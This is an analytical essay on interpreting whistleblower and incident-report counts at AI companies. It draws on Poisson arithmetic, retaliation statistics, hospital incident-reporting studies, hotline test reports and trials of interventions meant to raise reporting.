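Suppose an AI company received 66 reports last year and 40 this year. The company may have fewer problems, perhaps because it replaced a bullying manager or automated a test that people used to forget to run. Staff may trust the channel less, perhaps because the people who reported problems last year heard nothing back. Or staff may be settling concerns elsewhere, in launch meetings or with a well-liked new head of safety.

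The right response differs across the three cases, even though the count is the same. If a board promotes the hotline in the third case, it may draw people away from a route that works better. If it congratulates management in the second, it rewards the people who ignored the reports. Boeing's directors faced this problem in December 2023, when they learned that reports to the Speak Up programme had fallen.

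Simpler explanations should be checked before any of these. The company may have changed what it logs, merged two categories or laid off a fifth of its staff. The total also varies by chance. If reports arrive independently at an average of 66 a year, the yearly total will fall outside 58 to 74 about one year in three. A drop from 66 to 50 could well be chance, while a drop to 40 probably reflects a real change.

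A rise in the reporting rate is just as ambiguous. NAVEX links the record 2025 rate partly to stronger reporting cultures, but it could also reflect more misconduct, or customers logging reports from more sources than before.

### How long a silence has to last

AI safety reports are likely to be a small part of what a company receives, and small numbers are harder to interpret. A company with 4,000 employees and NAVEX's median rate of 1.65 reports per 100 employees would expect 66 reports a year. If 5% of them concerned AI safety, it would receive 3.3 such reports a year. The 5% is an assumption, since nobody publishes the real share. If the share were instead 0.69%, the same as for product quality and safety reports in NAVEX's data, the company would expect about one AI safety report every two years.

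The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If a period averages *λ* events, the probability of none is *e*^(−*λ*). At 3.3 safety reports a year, a quarter averages 0.825, so the chance of no reports in a quarter is *e*^(−0.825), or 44%. The chance of no reports is 4% over one year and 0.1% over two.

| Assumed reports per 100 employees | Safety reports expected per year | Chance of none in a quarter | Chance of none in a year | Chance of none in two years |
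|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 (NAVEX median) | 3.3 | 44% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1.06 (NAVEX, hotline and web only) | 2.1 | 59% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 0.22 (ASIC median) | 0.44 | 90% | 64% | 41% |

A healthy channel that receives 3.3 safety reports a year would have about seven silent quarters every four years, so one silent quarter is very weak evidence of a problem. If directors initially see a 10% chance that staff have entirely stopped using the channel for safety concerns, one silent quarter should raise their estimate to only about 20%. A silent year should raise it to about 75%, which justifies asking questions. At the ASIC rate, though, even two silent years would be ordinary.

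The Poisson model probably makes silence look more alarming than it is. Real reports cluster, because one troubled launch can prompt three people to write in the same week. With the same yearly average, clustered reports leave longer gaps than independent ones.

If every safety report stopped, the expected company-wide total would fall from 66 to about 63, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. A board that looks only at the total could see it stay stable for years while its engineers reported nothing.

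By the same arithmetic, an Australian company with 2,500 employees and ASIC's median reporting rate would expect 5.5 reports a year and have less than a 1% chance of receiving none. ASIC surveyed 80 companies of at least that size, and six received no reports. At the median rate, there would be less than a 50% chance that any of them would receive none. Those six must differ from the typical company in their problems, their channels or their records, but the survey doesn't show which.

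### The claim that internal reporters face more retaliation

Counts can mislead employees as well as boards. AIWI warns AI company staff that reporting internally may raise their risk, citing a finding that over 90% of retaliation cases involve internal reporters. The figure comes from eight years of cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Dodd-Frank Act, which deal mainly with corporate fraud. In *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, Kohn, Petit and colleagues write more definitely that internal reporters "face higher rates of retaliation" than people who go to the government.

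The share of retaliation cases brought by people who reported internally doesn't show whether internal reporting is riskier, because it leaves out how many people reported each way. Suppose 1,000 people report misconduct and 100 of them bring retaliation cases, 90 after reporting internally and 10 after reporting externally. If 900 of the 1,000 reported internally, both groups have a rate of 10%. If fewer did, the internal rate is higher, and if more did, it is lower.

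| Internal reporters | External reporters | Internal reporters with a case | External reporters with a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 250 | 12% | 4% |
| 900 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 980 | 20 | 9% | 50% |

The same evidence about cases means that internal reporting is riskier than reporting externally if fewer than 90% of reporters report only internally, and less risky if more than 90% do.

The available estimates fall on both sides. Posner, in *Are Most Whistleblowers Just Rogue Employees Out For a Buck?*, cites a survey of 4,600 employees in which only 2% reported misconduct externally. That is close to the bottom row of the table, but the survey is old and covers misconduct in general, and people who report securities fraud may go outside much more often. AIWI's figure that 75% of whistleblowers in successful SEC cases had first reported internally would point to the top row, but it includes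 only people who eventually went to the SEC, so it can't represent everyone who reports.

Court cases also leave out employees who suffered retaliation but never sued, and the law affects who has a claim worth bringing. Kohn and colleagues suggest that anonymity has helped protect people who report to the government, since a company can't punish someone it can't identify. If that explains the difference, an engineer might get some of the same protection from an anonymous internal line, provided the contents of her report don't reveal who she is.

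Kohn is a lawyer for whistleblowers, and people at the same law firm co-wrote the underlying paper, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Vast Majority of Corporate Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Stem from Internal Disclosures*. They use the figure to argue for protecting internal reporters by law. It is good evidence for that, because if most retaliation cases involve people who reported internally, a statute that excludes those people fails to cover most cases. The figure doesn't show which route is safer for an individual employee. For someone deciding where to report, gaps in legal protection and her company's treatment of earlier reporters are better reasons for caution.

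### Measures that are more informative than a count

Of the companies ASIC surveyed, 92% told senior managers how many reports came in, but only 43% told them how long cases took. Several other figures would be more useful to a board, and most are already in the case-handling system.

A long delay between an incident and the report can be a sign that staff hesitated. The median delay in NAVEX's data is 8 days overall and 15 for accounting matters. If the delay at a company grows from one week to five, staff may be waiting until they feel they have no choice, and this change could appear before the number of reports falls. The measure leaves out people who never report.

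A rising share of anonymous reports may indicate growing fear, especially if fewer anonymous reporters come back to read the reply. In ASIC's sample, companies where at most a quarter of reports were anonymous had a median rate of 0.75, compared with 0.49 at companies where more than three-quarters were anonymous. Each group contained only about ten companies, so this is weak evidence at most. The share is also likely to rise for harmless reasons when a company has just introduced an anonymous web form.

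To spot neglect, a board could check the time to the first real reply and the age of the oldest open case, with same-day closures shown separately. Speed alone is a bad target because a quick investigation can be shallow. The four Australian companies that averaged less than three weeks per investigation confirmed 15% of reports, while slower companies confirmed between 26% and 33%, though four companies are too few to prove much.

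Employees most want their reports to lead to action, and the share of confirmed reports that led to none shows whether the channel achieves this. That share was 13.7% in NAVEX's data for 2025, a five-year low, but 35.9% among organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees. A board could ask why no action was taken in each such case, and how many of the reporters learned what had been done.

None of these percentages is useful for a channel that receives three safety reports a year, because a single report would move the substantiation rate by a third. Directors would learn more from reading all three reports and management's replies, which is roughly what SB 53's quarterly sharing rule would give them. They could also have someone send the channel a test report to see who answers, a method with its own research literature.

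To learn about concerns that never reached the channel, a company has to look beyond the channel's records. After an incident, investigators can ask whether anyone had noticed the problem earlier and whom they told. A company can also survey its staff, although 58% of the companies in ASIC's sample had not sought any feedback on the subject in the past year.

An anonymous survey can show a board how many problems go unreported, which the reporting channel's own log cannot. Suppose 2,000 of the AI company's 4,000 employees answer one, and 40 say they noticed a safety problem in the past year. If 26 settled it with their manager, two used the channel and 12 told nobody, the board learns that about 30% of the noticed problems went unreported, and it can ask those 12 why. The log would show the same two reports even if the other 38 had all told nobody. With only 40 people, the 30% figure could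 be off by 14 percentage points either way, and the most frightened employees may not have answered the survey.

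## What hospital staff say about incident reporting, and what the reports miss

An anonymous survey depends on what staff remember and are willing to admit. Hospitals also keep medical records, which describe what happened to a patient whether or not anyone filed a report. Researchers can search those records for harm and then check how much of it the reporting system picked up.

Hospital reporting systems also resemble an AI safety channel more closely than fraud hotlines do, because most of the reports they receive are technical. A nurse who discovers that a patient got twice the intended dose fills in a form describing the event, its effect on the patient and, if she knows it, the cause. Staff can report near misses the same way, and sometimes a colleague's conduct. A risk manager or patient safety officer then decides whether to investigate. US hospitals that treat patients under Medicare,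 the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, must track harmful events and analyse their causes. Most rely on staff reports to do so.

### Reports compared with an independent count

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a national study by the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, compared the harm found in medical records with the harm hospital staff had reported. The office took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened the patients' records and flagged 420 cases, which physicians then reviewed. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, not always through a mistake. The office described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether its incident reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293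 events, of which staff had reported 40, or 14%.

Staff were no more likely to report serious harm. They had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after treatment with blood-thinning drugs.

This is odd, because staff say severity prompts them to report. In *Documentation of in-hospital falls on incident reports*, Haines, Cornwell and colleagues (2008) asked staff on 30 Australian wards what made them more or less likely to report a fall. In 66 of the 416 comments, staff said an injury would make a report more likely. The two findings are consistent if staff report harm that is easy to recognise. In the American sample, they reported every fall but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. A fall happens at a particular moment, and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas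 an infection develops over days and can look like part of the illness.

Hospital administrators gave a similar explanation. They judged that staff probably hadn't considered 62% of all the events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. Even if staff had reported that whole second group, the system would still have captured only 38% of the harmful events. Administrators at 34 hospitals told the office they wanted staff to report any harm, yet none of those hospitals kept a list of events that staff had to report.

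But the administrators were guessing at other people's reasons, and a manager may find it easier to believe that nurses misunderstood the rules than that they were afraid. Hospitals also answered about two years after the events and may not have found some reports, so the true share could be above 14%.

The office repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) reports that hospitals missed half of the harm events, down from 86% in the earlier study. But the new study counted an event as captured if it appeared in any surveillance system, whether or not an employee had reported it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient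 monitoring flagged 40%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from hospitals searching their own data rather than from staff becoming more willing to report.

| | Patients discharged in 2008 | Patients discharged in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events with an answer from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%), with another 16% unclear |
| What counted as captured | Entry in an incident reporting system | Entry in any reporting or surveillance system |
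| Investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Led to a change | 5 | 11 |

In the later study too, many staff did not recognise the events as harm, which explained 46% of the missed events. For another 20%, staff said they couldn't tell the event apart from the patient's underlying disease, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*.

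Hospitals often did not report events to regulators even when they knew about them. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, but they had reported only five. Two of the events they did not report to states had contributed to a patient's death. The office asked why and found that hospitals had either misread the criteria or could not tell whether they had reported the event. Fifteen events are too few for a precise rate, but the office has found the same problem in nursing homes. Its list of work on *Adverse Events* includes a 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in hospital.

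### What staff say stops them

Staff talk more about what happens after they report than about definitions. Alsaleh, Alsaeed and colleagues (2021) surveyed 208 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at four hospitals for *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*. The barrier that respondents named most often was a lack of feedback after submitting a report (31.3%), followed by long and complicated forms (30.3%) and fear of punishment (18.8%).

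In the same survey, 77.4% had filed no report of a medication error in the past 12 months. Many of them may have had nothing to report, since 78.8% said they had never been involved in such an error, though some of those must have been mistaken or reluctant to admit it. Of the 470 people approached, 44% took part. The study's abstract gives a response rate of 96.7%, which leaves out the 255 people who refused a questionnaire.

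Some hospital staff keep reporting incidents even when they get little feedback. For *Understanding Engagement With Incident Reporting Systems Among NHS Healthcare Professionals*, Mahajan, Parpia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 73 staff at a large hospital in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Only a fifth consistently received feedback on their reports and many had never received any, yet 50 of the 73 had filed a report in the past year.

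Some hospital staff who hear nothing back after a report still believe that it was acted on, unlike the employee in the model of lost belief. *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians* (Anderson, Stephens and colleagues, 2024) received answers from 39 of 116 surgeons at the University of Kentucky. About 64% complained of poor feedback on changes made after a report, but 72% believed that supervisors acted on safety concerns. Among senior surgeons, 20 of 24 believed this, compared with 8 of 15 residents, who are qualified doctors still training as surgeons. Senior surgeons are better placed to see what becomes of a report, and some of them may be the supervisors in question. Staff who can't see the result for themselves need feedback most.

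Interviews give a better idea of how people stop reporting. Dlaba, Scheepers and colleagues (2026), in *Policy implementers' perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, held 23 focus groups with 123 staff at three public hospitals in South Africa. One doctor said, "I filled in hundreds of PSIs, but nothing has happened", meaning patient safety incident forms. The doctor was still reporting the same incidents as three years earlier and had lost motivation. Another doctor saw little point in reporting a fall from a broken bed when the hospital had no money for a new one. Feedback alone would not help much in that case, because an honest reply would confirm that nothing was going to change.

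Empty replies can discourage people too. For *Beyond the report* (2026), Beecham, Brady and colleagues interviewed 14 clinicians in the maternity service of a UK teaching hospital. Some were frustrated by generic answers, such as "we are recruiting", that didn't address what they had reported.

A hospital in Lampung, Indonesia, had recorded no incidents, internally or externally, for three years, although its accreditation required a working incident reporting system. Pramesona, Sukohar and colleagues interviewed 15 of its nurses for *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting* (2023). Several didn't know what to report or where, one had never seen a form, and others feared blame, lawsuits or a transfer to another unit. But one nurse said, "We did it, we reported it, but there has been no response!" If that happened within the three years, the hospital's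 record was wrong, and at least one report had disappeared between the ward and the safety committee. The nurse may also have meant an older report, or one made only by word of mouth. A director who saw the record of zero incidents could not have known whether nurses weren't reporting or their reports were being ignored.

### Forms, time and other places to write

Long forms discourage staff from reporting and lead them to record incidents elsewhere. Many of the South African nurses and doctors preferred to write an incident in the patient's notes, which was quicker and felt safer than using a system that passed reports to the national level. Pharmacists kept their own file of minor medication errors and presented it at a quarterly meeting. They may have learned a good deal from it, but nobody outside the pharmacy could check whether the errors were minor. In the Australian study, one nurse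 said that the new computer program took longer than the paper form it had replaced, and that staff on a busy ward sometimes neglected to report as a result.

Restrictions on who may report can have a similar effect. At one of the South African hospitals, a manager did not let nurses in junior grades complete the form, even though they may be the first to see a patient fall. The manager's reason was that the form had to be well written because a court might read it.

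### Fear and rank

At the University of Kentucky, 67% of the surgeons felt that when an incident was reported, the person was written up rather than the problem. Nine of the 15 residents disagreed that staff felt comfortable speaking up when someone senior did something unsafe. Only 3 of the 15 thought that people in authority were open to safety concerns from staff, compared with 16 of the 24 senior surgeons. The percentages are rough because there were so few respondents, but the gap is wide and suggests that senior people's answers are a poor guide to whether staff can speak freely.

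In South Africa, the fear came from experience. A nurse described getting a formal warning from senior management, along with a colleague, because patients on their wards had developed pressure ulcers. Other nurses said that managers had introduced the reporting guidelines by warning that staff could face litigation or jail if they did not report, so staff had reason to fear both reporting and not reporting.

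Fear also affects what people put in the reports they do file. Before their interviews, Beecham and colleagues analysed 400 consecutive incident reports from the maternity service. The most common subjects were discrepancies in documentation (29%), communication (26%) and the transfer of patients (26%). The reports contained little about conflict between staff or about near misses. In the interviews, clinicians said that they often left out bullying and disputes with colleagues, partly because the system was not anonymous. Someone who had only the reports might have concluded that the unit had a paperwork problem and got on well. (English hospitals also have speak-up guardians, whose job includes hearing concerns of this kind.)

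### Comparing the reasons

| Study | Missing feedback or action | Time or forms | Fear or blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsaleh and colleagues, 208 staff | 31% name missing feedback | 30% | 19% |
| Anderson and colleagues, 39 surgeons | 64% say feedback is poor | No overall figure | 67% say the person is written up |
| Mahajan and colleagues, 73 staff | A fifth always get feedback | Named, without a figure | Over a quarter link the system with complaints |

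These percentages measure different things because the Kuwaiti respondents named barriers to their own reporting, while the American surgeons agreed or disagreed with statements about their department. A surgeon who agrees that reports feel like accusations may still file them.

*Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025) sorted complaints from 52 health professionals about how their reports had been processed. The most common complaint, mentioned 19 times, was that reports rarely led to change. Missing feedback was mentioned 12 times, and blame or fear 7 times. But all of these people had filed reports, so the sample excluded anyone who was too afraid to report at all.

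The *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* (2025), a wider source, gives fear more weight. It describes a culture that penalises reporters as a major deterrent, compounded by a lack of feedback and organisational learning, and found that studies also frequently cited workload. Fear, lack of feedback and workload are therefore all typical complaints, at least in maternity care, but their order depends on whom researchers ask and how. The hospital evidence does not settle whether more people stay silent out of fear or because they think reporting is futile.

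### What stated reasons leave out

A survey of barriers to reporting can cover only the problems that respondents noticed. Someone who assumed an infection was a normal part of an illness won't say that a long form kept her from reporting it. In the 2012 review, administrators judged that staff hadn't seen nearly three-quarters of the unreported events as reportable. If the administrators were roughly right, better feedback and shorter forms would mainly address the remaining quarter.

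Staff and administrators also tend to blame each other. Staff complain that management doesn't reply, and administrators say that staff don't understand what counts as harm. Both may be right, but neither group is impartial.

None of these surveys compared people who get feedback with people who don't, which is the least researchers would need to do to find out whether missing feedback reduces reporting. If people who report every month complain about feedback as much as those who never report, then missing feedback is a real grievance but doesn't explain why some people don't report. Even a difference between the groups could have another cause, because a good manager may both reply to reports and make people less afraid to file them. Stronger evidence comes from changing the feedback and counting reports before and after, as some radiation oncology departments have done.

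Finally, each survey records opinions at one time, so it can't show that a channel used to work better. The South African doctor who gave up hope after hundreds of forms describes a decline, but that is one person's memory.

### When a system collects too much

Heavy use can also make a reporting system fail. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2015), Macrae, a psychologist at Oxford, criticised how health care had copied the idea of learning from incidents. He argued that hospitals had spent 15 years on online forms, categories and databases, and had neglected the slower work of investigating incidents and changing practice. Patient Safety Learning summarised the problem as "we collect too much and do too little".

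By the time Macrae wrote, the National Reporting and Learning System for England and Wales was receiving about 1.5 million reports a year. At ten minutes each, just reading them would take 250,000 hours a year, or about 150 people working full time, with no time left for investigation.

*Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, argues that so large a collection can be useful. It came from a research group that had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care. The group agreed that simply aiming for more reports is not a desirable answer to under-reporting. But it had developed a way of drawing lessons from the reports with a mix of research methods, and it saw an opportunity to target specific disciplines. This is a fair answer as far as research goes, but the national system received 50,000 reports about every twelve days, and the group's work doesn't help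 someone who filed one of the others and is waiting to hear about it.

Overload also occurs within single hospitals. In the interview study *Acting between guidelines and reality*, first-line managers said they wanted to analyse every report and reply to each reporter in writing. They received too many to do this, so they left the reports they considered minor unattended, and generally regarded this as a failure. An employee whose first report is about something minor therefore learns not to expect a reply.

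Triage is supposed to prevent such problems, but it depends on accurate information. At Ninewells Hospital in Scotland, staff reported 3,142 surgical incidents between 2004 and 2009, and 81 of them carried the most serious grade. The *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system* found that 19 of the 81 did not meet the criteria for that grade and that 31 lacked vital information. Reviewers therefore spent time on misgraded incidents and could not fully understand some of the serious ones. The review does not cover whether any of the other 3,061 reports described serious incidents that had been graded too low, which would be a more dangerous mistake.

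England has since replaced the national system with Learn from Patient Safety Events and changed its guidance on how hospitals respond to incidents. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a 2025 review of the period before these changes, cites a study in which only 28% of staff who had reported an incident received feedback on the action taken, and 60% saw similar incidents happen again. The new guidance asks hospitals to concentrate on learning, which is close to what Macrae wanted. Beecham and colleagues interviewed staff working under this guidance and found that some had noticed a shift towards learning but still described feedback as inconsistent.

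The maternity staff said that switching reporting platforms had broken the continuity of the data and left them unsure how the hospital tracked earlier incidents. A company that switches hotline vendors could similarly lose its record of open cases and the past figures it would need to detect a decline in reporting.

### Do more reports mean safer hospitals?

There is little evidence that hospitals with more incident reports become safer, which we would expect if reports led to improvements. *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* cites earlier research that associates higher reporting rates with a well-established safety culture and better perceptions of teamwork. These mostly measure how people see their workplace, and a hospital with good teamwork can still harm as many patients as another. Sehgal describes the impact of reporting and learning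 systems as mixed.

The question is hard to answer from report counts because staff report so little of the harm. Suppose a hospital harms 300 patients a year and staff report 14% of the cases, or 42. If staff become a little more willing and report 21%, the hospital receives 63 reports, an increase of half, although it harms as many patients as before. If it halves the harm while staff become twice as willing to report, it still receives 42 reports, and neither improvement shows in the count. When most harm goes unreported, modest changes in willingness can easily outweigh changes in safety. A hospital has to count harm separately to learn whether it is becoming safer.

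### What carries over to AI companies

The most useful practice an AI company could take from hospitals is counting safety problems independently of staff reports. It could ask reviewers to examine a random sample of launches, training runs and internal deployments they had not worked on, looking for problems such as a required test with no stored result or a monitor that someone had switched off. It would then check how many of these problems anyone had reported. If the reviewers found 30 problems and staff had reported four of them, the company could estimate that its channel captured about 13%, with a margin of error from roughly 5% to 30%. A board would learn much more from this imprecise estimate than from an absence of reports. The reviewers would also have to ask about problems that people had settled in meetings, which the count could otherwise miss.

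The difference between falls and infections probably carries over to AI companies. The engineer's empty folder is more like an infection than a fall, because nothing visibly happens on the day the test is not run. A short list of examples, like the one the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended for hospitals, could help staff recognise such cases. A company would have to present the list only as examples, because the dangers of a new model may not be on any list.

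Other findings apply less well to AI companies, because safety concerns are rarer there. The first American review found that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients were harmed, so a nurse has many chances each year to find out whether reporting works. At an AI company that receives three safety reports a year, most engineers will never file one and will judge the channel by what they hear about other people's reports. Overload is unlikely at that volume, unless the company also collects near misses or sends automated alerts to the same inbox. The company could use AI to sort the reports, as Beecham and colleagues did with their 400, but they warn that such analysis amplifies gaps in the reports, such as bullying that nobody wrote down, instead of correcting them.

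AI safety concerns are also more disputed than hospital incidents. Physicians and hospital staff disagreed about what counted as harm even when the event had already happened and they had the patient's records. An engineer who thinks a launch is too risky is warning about harm that may never happen, so reviewers have no record of it to check. An independent count would therefore work for skipped tests and broken rules, but much less well for disagreements about judgement.

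Hospital staff often fear the consequences of reporting their own mistakes, and a promise not to punish honest errors addresses that fear. An engineer at an AI company is more likely to be reporting someone else's decision, perhaps an executive's, as the two OpenAI employees did when they warned that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly. The hospital evidence on such reports is thin but consistent. Residents doubted that they could challenge senior surgeons, and maternity staff left conflicts with colleagues out of their reports. An AI company's channel is therefore likely to capture less about its leaders' conduct than about its software's behavior.

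Hospitals failed to report 10 of the 15 events that they were required to report, and regulators of AI companies could face the same problem. Under SB 53, an AI company, like a hospital, first decides whether an event is a critical safety incident that it must report to the state. Hospitals got that decision wrong despite detailed criteria and decades of practice, and the errors were found only because an inspector independently reviewed the patients' records.

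## Experiments and field tests of what raises reporting

To find out what improves a reporting channel, researchers have to change part of it, such as the form or the feedback, and compare the reports that follow with those that would have arrived without the change. Few studies do both. A simpler test is to send the channel a report and wait for an answer, but this shows only whether the channel works at all.

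### Test reports to company hotlines

Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, drew a random sample of 250 large American companies and tried out their hotlines. He called the phone lines, followed the web links and sent anonymous inquiries to companies that accepted them online or by email. There were four scenarios, and each described possible misconduct and asked what to do:

- A city council member with influence over zoning wants to use the company's car park for a child's school.
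- A department is holding back invoices.
- A photograph shows a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally.
- A manager gives an account to colleagues who drink with the client, which leaves out an employee who abstains for religious reasons.

Soltes met at least one obstacle at 49 companies, or one in five. Two phone lines were dead, four email addresses bounced messages, and 13 reporting websites were incomplete or did not work. The most common obstacle, with 20 cases, was a link to the general website of an outside hotline firm. The firm's staff would send callers back to their own company for the right address. One company's "anonymous" address accepted messages only from company email accounts.

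Of the 638 inquiries that got through, companies left 64 (10%) unanswered after two weeks or closed them without replying. The first reply took 4.7 days on average, and this average varied by little more than a day across the four scenarios. Soltes concluded in 2018 that critics exaggerate when they say companies routinely ignore their hotlines. In the published version, *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), he gave more prominence to the 10%. The results probably overstate how responsive companies are in general, because the large companies studied are more likely than smaller ones to have a compliance department.

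A test report can reveal neglect that usage counts don't show, because the sender knows that a report went in. It also gives directors an answer within weeks. In the earlier example, one silent quarter raised the directors' estimate that the safety channel had failed from 10% to only about 20%. If they start with the same 10% estimate that nobody is answering the line, and working lines leave 10% of reports unanswered, as in Soltes's test, one unanswered test report raises their estimate to 53%. A second raises it to 92% if the two failures are independent.

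Soltes suspects that many of the broken hotlines once worked but that companies failed to maintain them. Confirming this would require testing the same companies repeatedly. He also found that companies with apparently strong financial controls were, if anything, more likely to have obstacles to reporting through their hotlines, so a board can't assume that a well-run company has a working hotline.

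An answer doesn't prove that the company handles reports well. Of the 46 companies that replied directly to the car park question, about half said yes and half said no. Two companies sent the invoice question to local human resources staff, although it could have involved false accounts. A company with a working hotline may also fail to investigate the reports it receives. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a security company whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year that nobody adequately investigated before 2014. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to one theft that cost the company over $100,000. Acting on the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

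Test reports deceive the people who answer them and take up their time. Soltes's university decided that his study was not human-subjects research, because the inquiries went to companies, but its lawyers worried about misrepresentation. He therefore asked about conduct that might be wrong instead of alleging that someone had broken a rule, gave too little detail to justify an expensive investigation, and agreed not to name the companies. Even so, one company replied that it had hired an outside forensics expert.

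A board that tests its own hotline with a made-up report can authorise the deception and tell the handlers soon afterwards, but it should avoid inventing an accusation against a real employee. At an AI company, at least one made-up report should concern a technical problem, such as a missing test result, because a compliance team that handles a harassment complaint well may still fail to recognise a skipped cyber test.

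### Trials that compared wards with and without changes

*Interventions to improve reporting of medication errors in hospitals* (Gleeson, Dalton and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 studies of attempts to increase reporting. Every study found more reports after the change. In one anaesthesia department, near-miss reports rose from 1.3 a month to 50. But only one study had a control group. Evans and colleagues ran that trial at six hospitals in South Australia, where 10 units received a package of changes and 10 similar units did not.

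The package addressed several complaints. A one-page form replaced a three-page one, and staff could also report at any hour on a free phone line. Manuals, posters and meetings explained what to report. Some staff believed that nurse managers used reports against them, so reports went first to a patient safety manager instead. Newsletters described what investigators had found, and people who reported the most serious incidents got an individual reply.

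| Reports per 10,000 bed days | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards with the package | 82.8 | 189.6 | +106.8 |
| Control wards | 54.5 | 101.0 | +46.5 |
| Difference | | | +60.3 |

Reports nearly doubled on the control wards too. Evans and colleagues could therefore attribute only the difference to the package, about 60 reports per 10,000 bed days, with a margin of error from 24 to 97. Without the control wards, they would have attributed 107. The advantage is smaller in proportional terms, since reports multiplied by 2.3 with the package and by 1.9 without it.

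Reporting on the control wards may have risen partly because of the trial itself. Staff there filed 20 reports through the new form and phone line, so they had evidently heard of them. If this raised reporting, the trial understates the intervention's effect. But statewide safety training was also under way and may have contributed to the rise. In the city hospitals, the researchers did not assign units at random, and the wards that got the package already reported more than the others, so they may have been readier to improve.

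Reporting rose among nurses on the wards and doctors in emergency departments, but not among ward doctors or emergency nurses. It did not rise in intensive care units, perhaps because the project team could not reach the 240 doctors and nurses who worked there. Doctors still filed only about 5% of all reports, mostly from the three units where doctors had at least three feedback sessions. The feedback may have raised reporting, but doctors who attend such sessions may be keener to report anyway.

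The trial counted reports for 40 weeks, so it does not show whether the effect outlasted the project. It also can't identify which part of the package worked, because all the changes were made at once. Of the two new routes, staff preferred the short form, which they used for 79% of reports. They made the other 21% by phone, which took more than nine minutes per report on average.

*Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care* (2012), a Cochrane review, found less consistent success when it accepted only studies with a control group or a series of measurements over time. Only four studies qualified. Two found a significant improvement, in one case only from the ninth month, and two did not. This mixed record is probably closer to the truth than 17 successes out of 17, because hospitals have little reason to publish results when a new reporting form changes nothing.

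The evidence is better for training doctors and other health professionals to report harmful side effects of drugs. AAFP's *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (2025) summarises a review of 15 studies, eight of them randomised trials, with more than 60,000 participants. But doctors who report a side effect usually aren't accusing anyone, so training may achieve less where fear is the main obstacle. The effect of training can also vary from place to place. *The co-design, implementation and evaluation of a serious board game* describes a game used to teach junior doctors at two hospitals to report safety concerns. Reporting changed significantly at one hospital but not at the other, where about three-quarters of the doctors said they discussed concerns informally.

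None of these trials isolates the effect of feedback, which is central to the model of lost belief. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a project at a Los Angeles hospital that was built around feedback. Nurses helped choose one type of medication error that worried them, learned to write more informative reports and were asked to report that error for three months. They then heard what had contributed to the error and what their unit planned to do about it. Tests on three units showed that the method was practical and that nurses liked it, but the tests were too small to show more. The researchers designed them to prepare for a trial that randomly assigns 20 nursing units to the SAFE Loop or to usual care.

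### A new reporting system in radiation oncology

Radiation oncology departments resemble AI safety teams in that the work is technical, several professions check each other's results, and many errors are invisible unless someone looks for them. Adamson, Beldham-Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating incident learning systems and safety culture in two radiation oncology departments*, surveyed 94 staff in two Australian health districts. While 37% saw no barriers to reporting, 31% said it took too long, 22% did not understand the system, 20% found it hard to access, and 18% were deterred by fear of negative action.

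One of the two districts, Western Sydney, then built a new electronic system inside software that staff already used. A team from all the main professions reviewed each report within 24 hours, and staff received feedback through monthly meetings and summaries. Crouch, Adamson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in radiation oncology*, repeated the survey in that district after the first year.

| Western Sydney only | Before | After |
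|---|---|---|
| Staff who see no barriers to reporting | 34% | 43% |
| Staff who say reporting takes too long | 31% | 35% |
| Staff who have seen or suffered negative action over a report | 20% | 23% |
| Staff who think the department has shown it can learn from incidents | 24% | 46% |
| Reports in 12 months | 298 | 361 |

The rise from 34% to 43% could easily be chance. With 70 respondents before and 65 after, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 percentage points. Complaints about time did not fall, although the department had designed the system for quick data entry. Crouch and colleagues suggest that this barrier may have grown because others shrank. That explanation is not very convincing, because respondents could name several barriers and so could cite time whatever else they chose.

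The number of reports per course of treatment rose by 22%, more than chance alone would usually produce. To credit the new system with that rise, we would need to know how many reports staff would have filed without it. The pandemic disrupted the department during the same period, and a full-time safety specialist and new training supported the system. On Evans and colleagues' control wards, reports rose by 85% without the package. If a similar trend had been under way in Western Sydney, a 22% rise would be disappointing. Staff in the second district had answered the first survey and could have served as a comparison, but the follow-up left them out.

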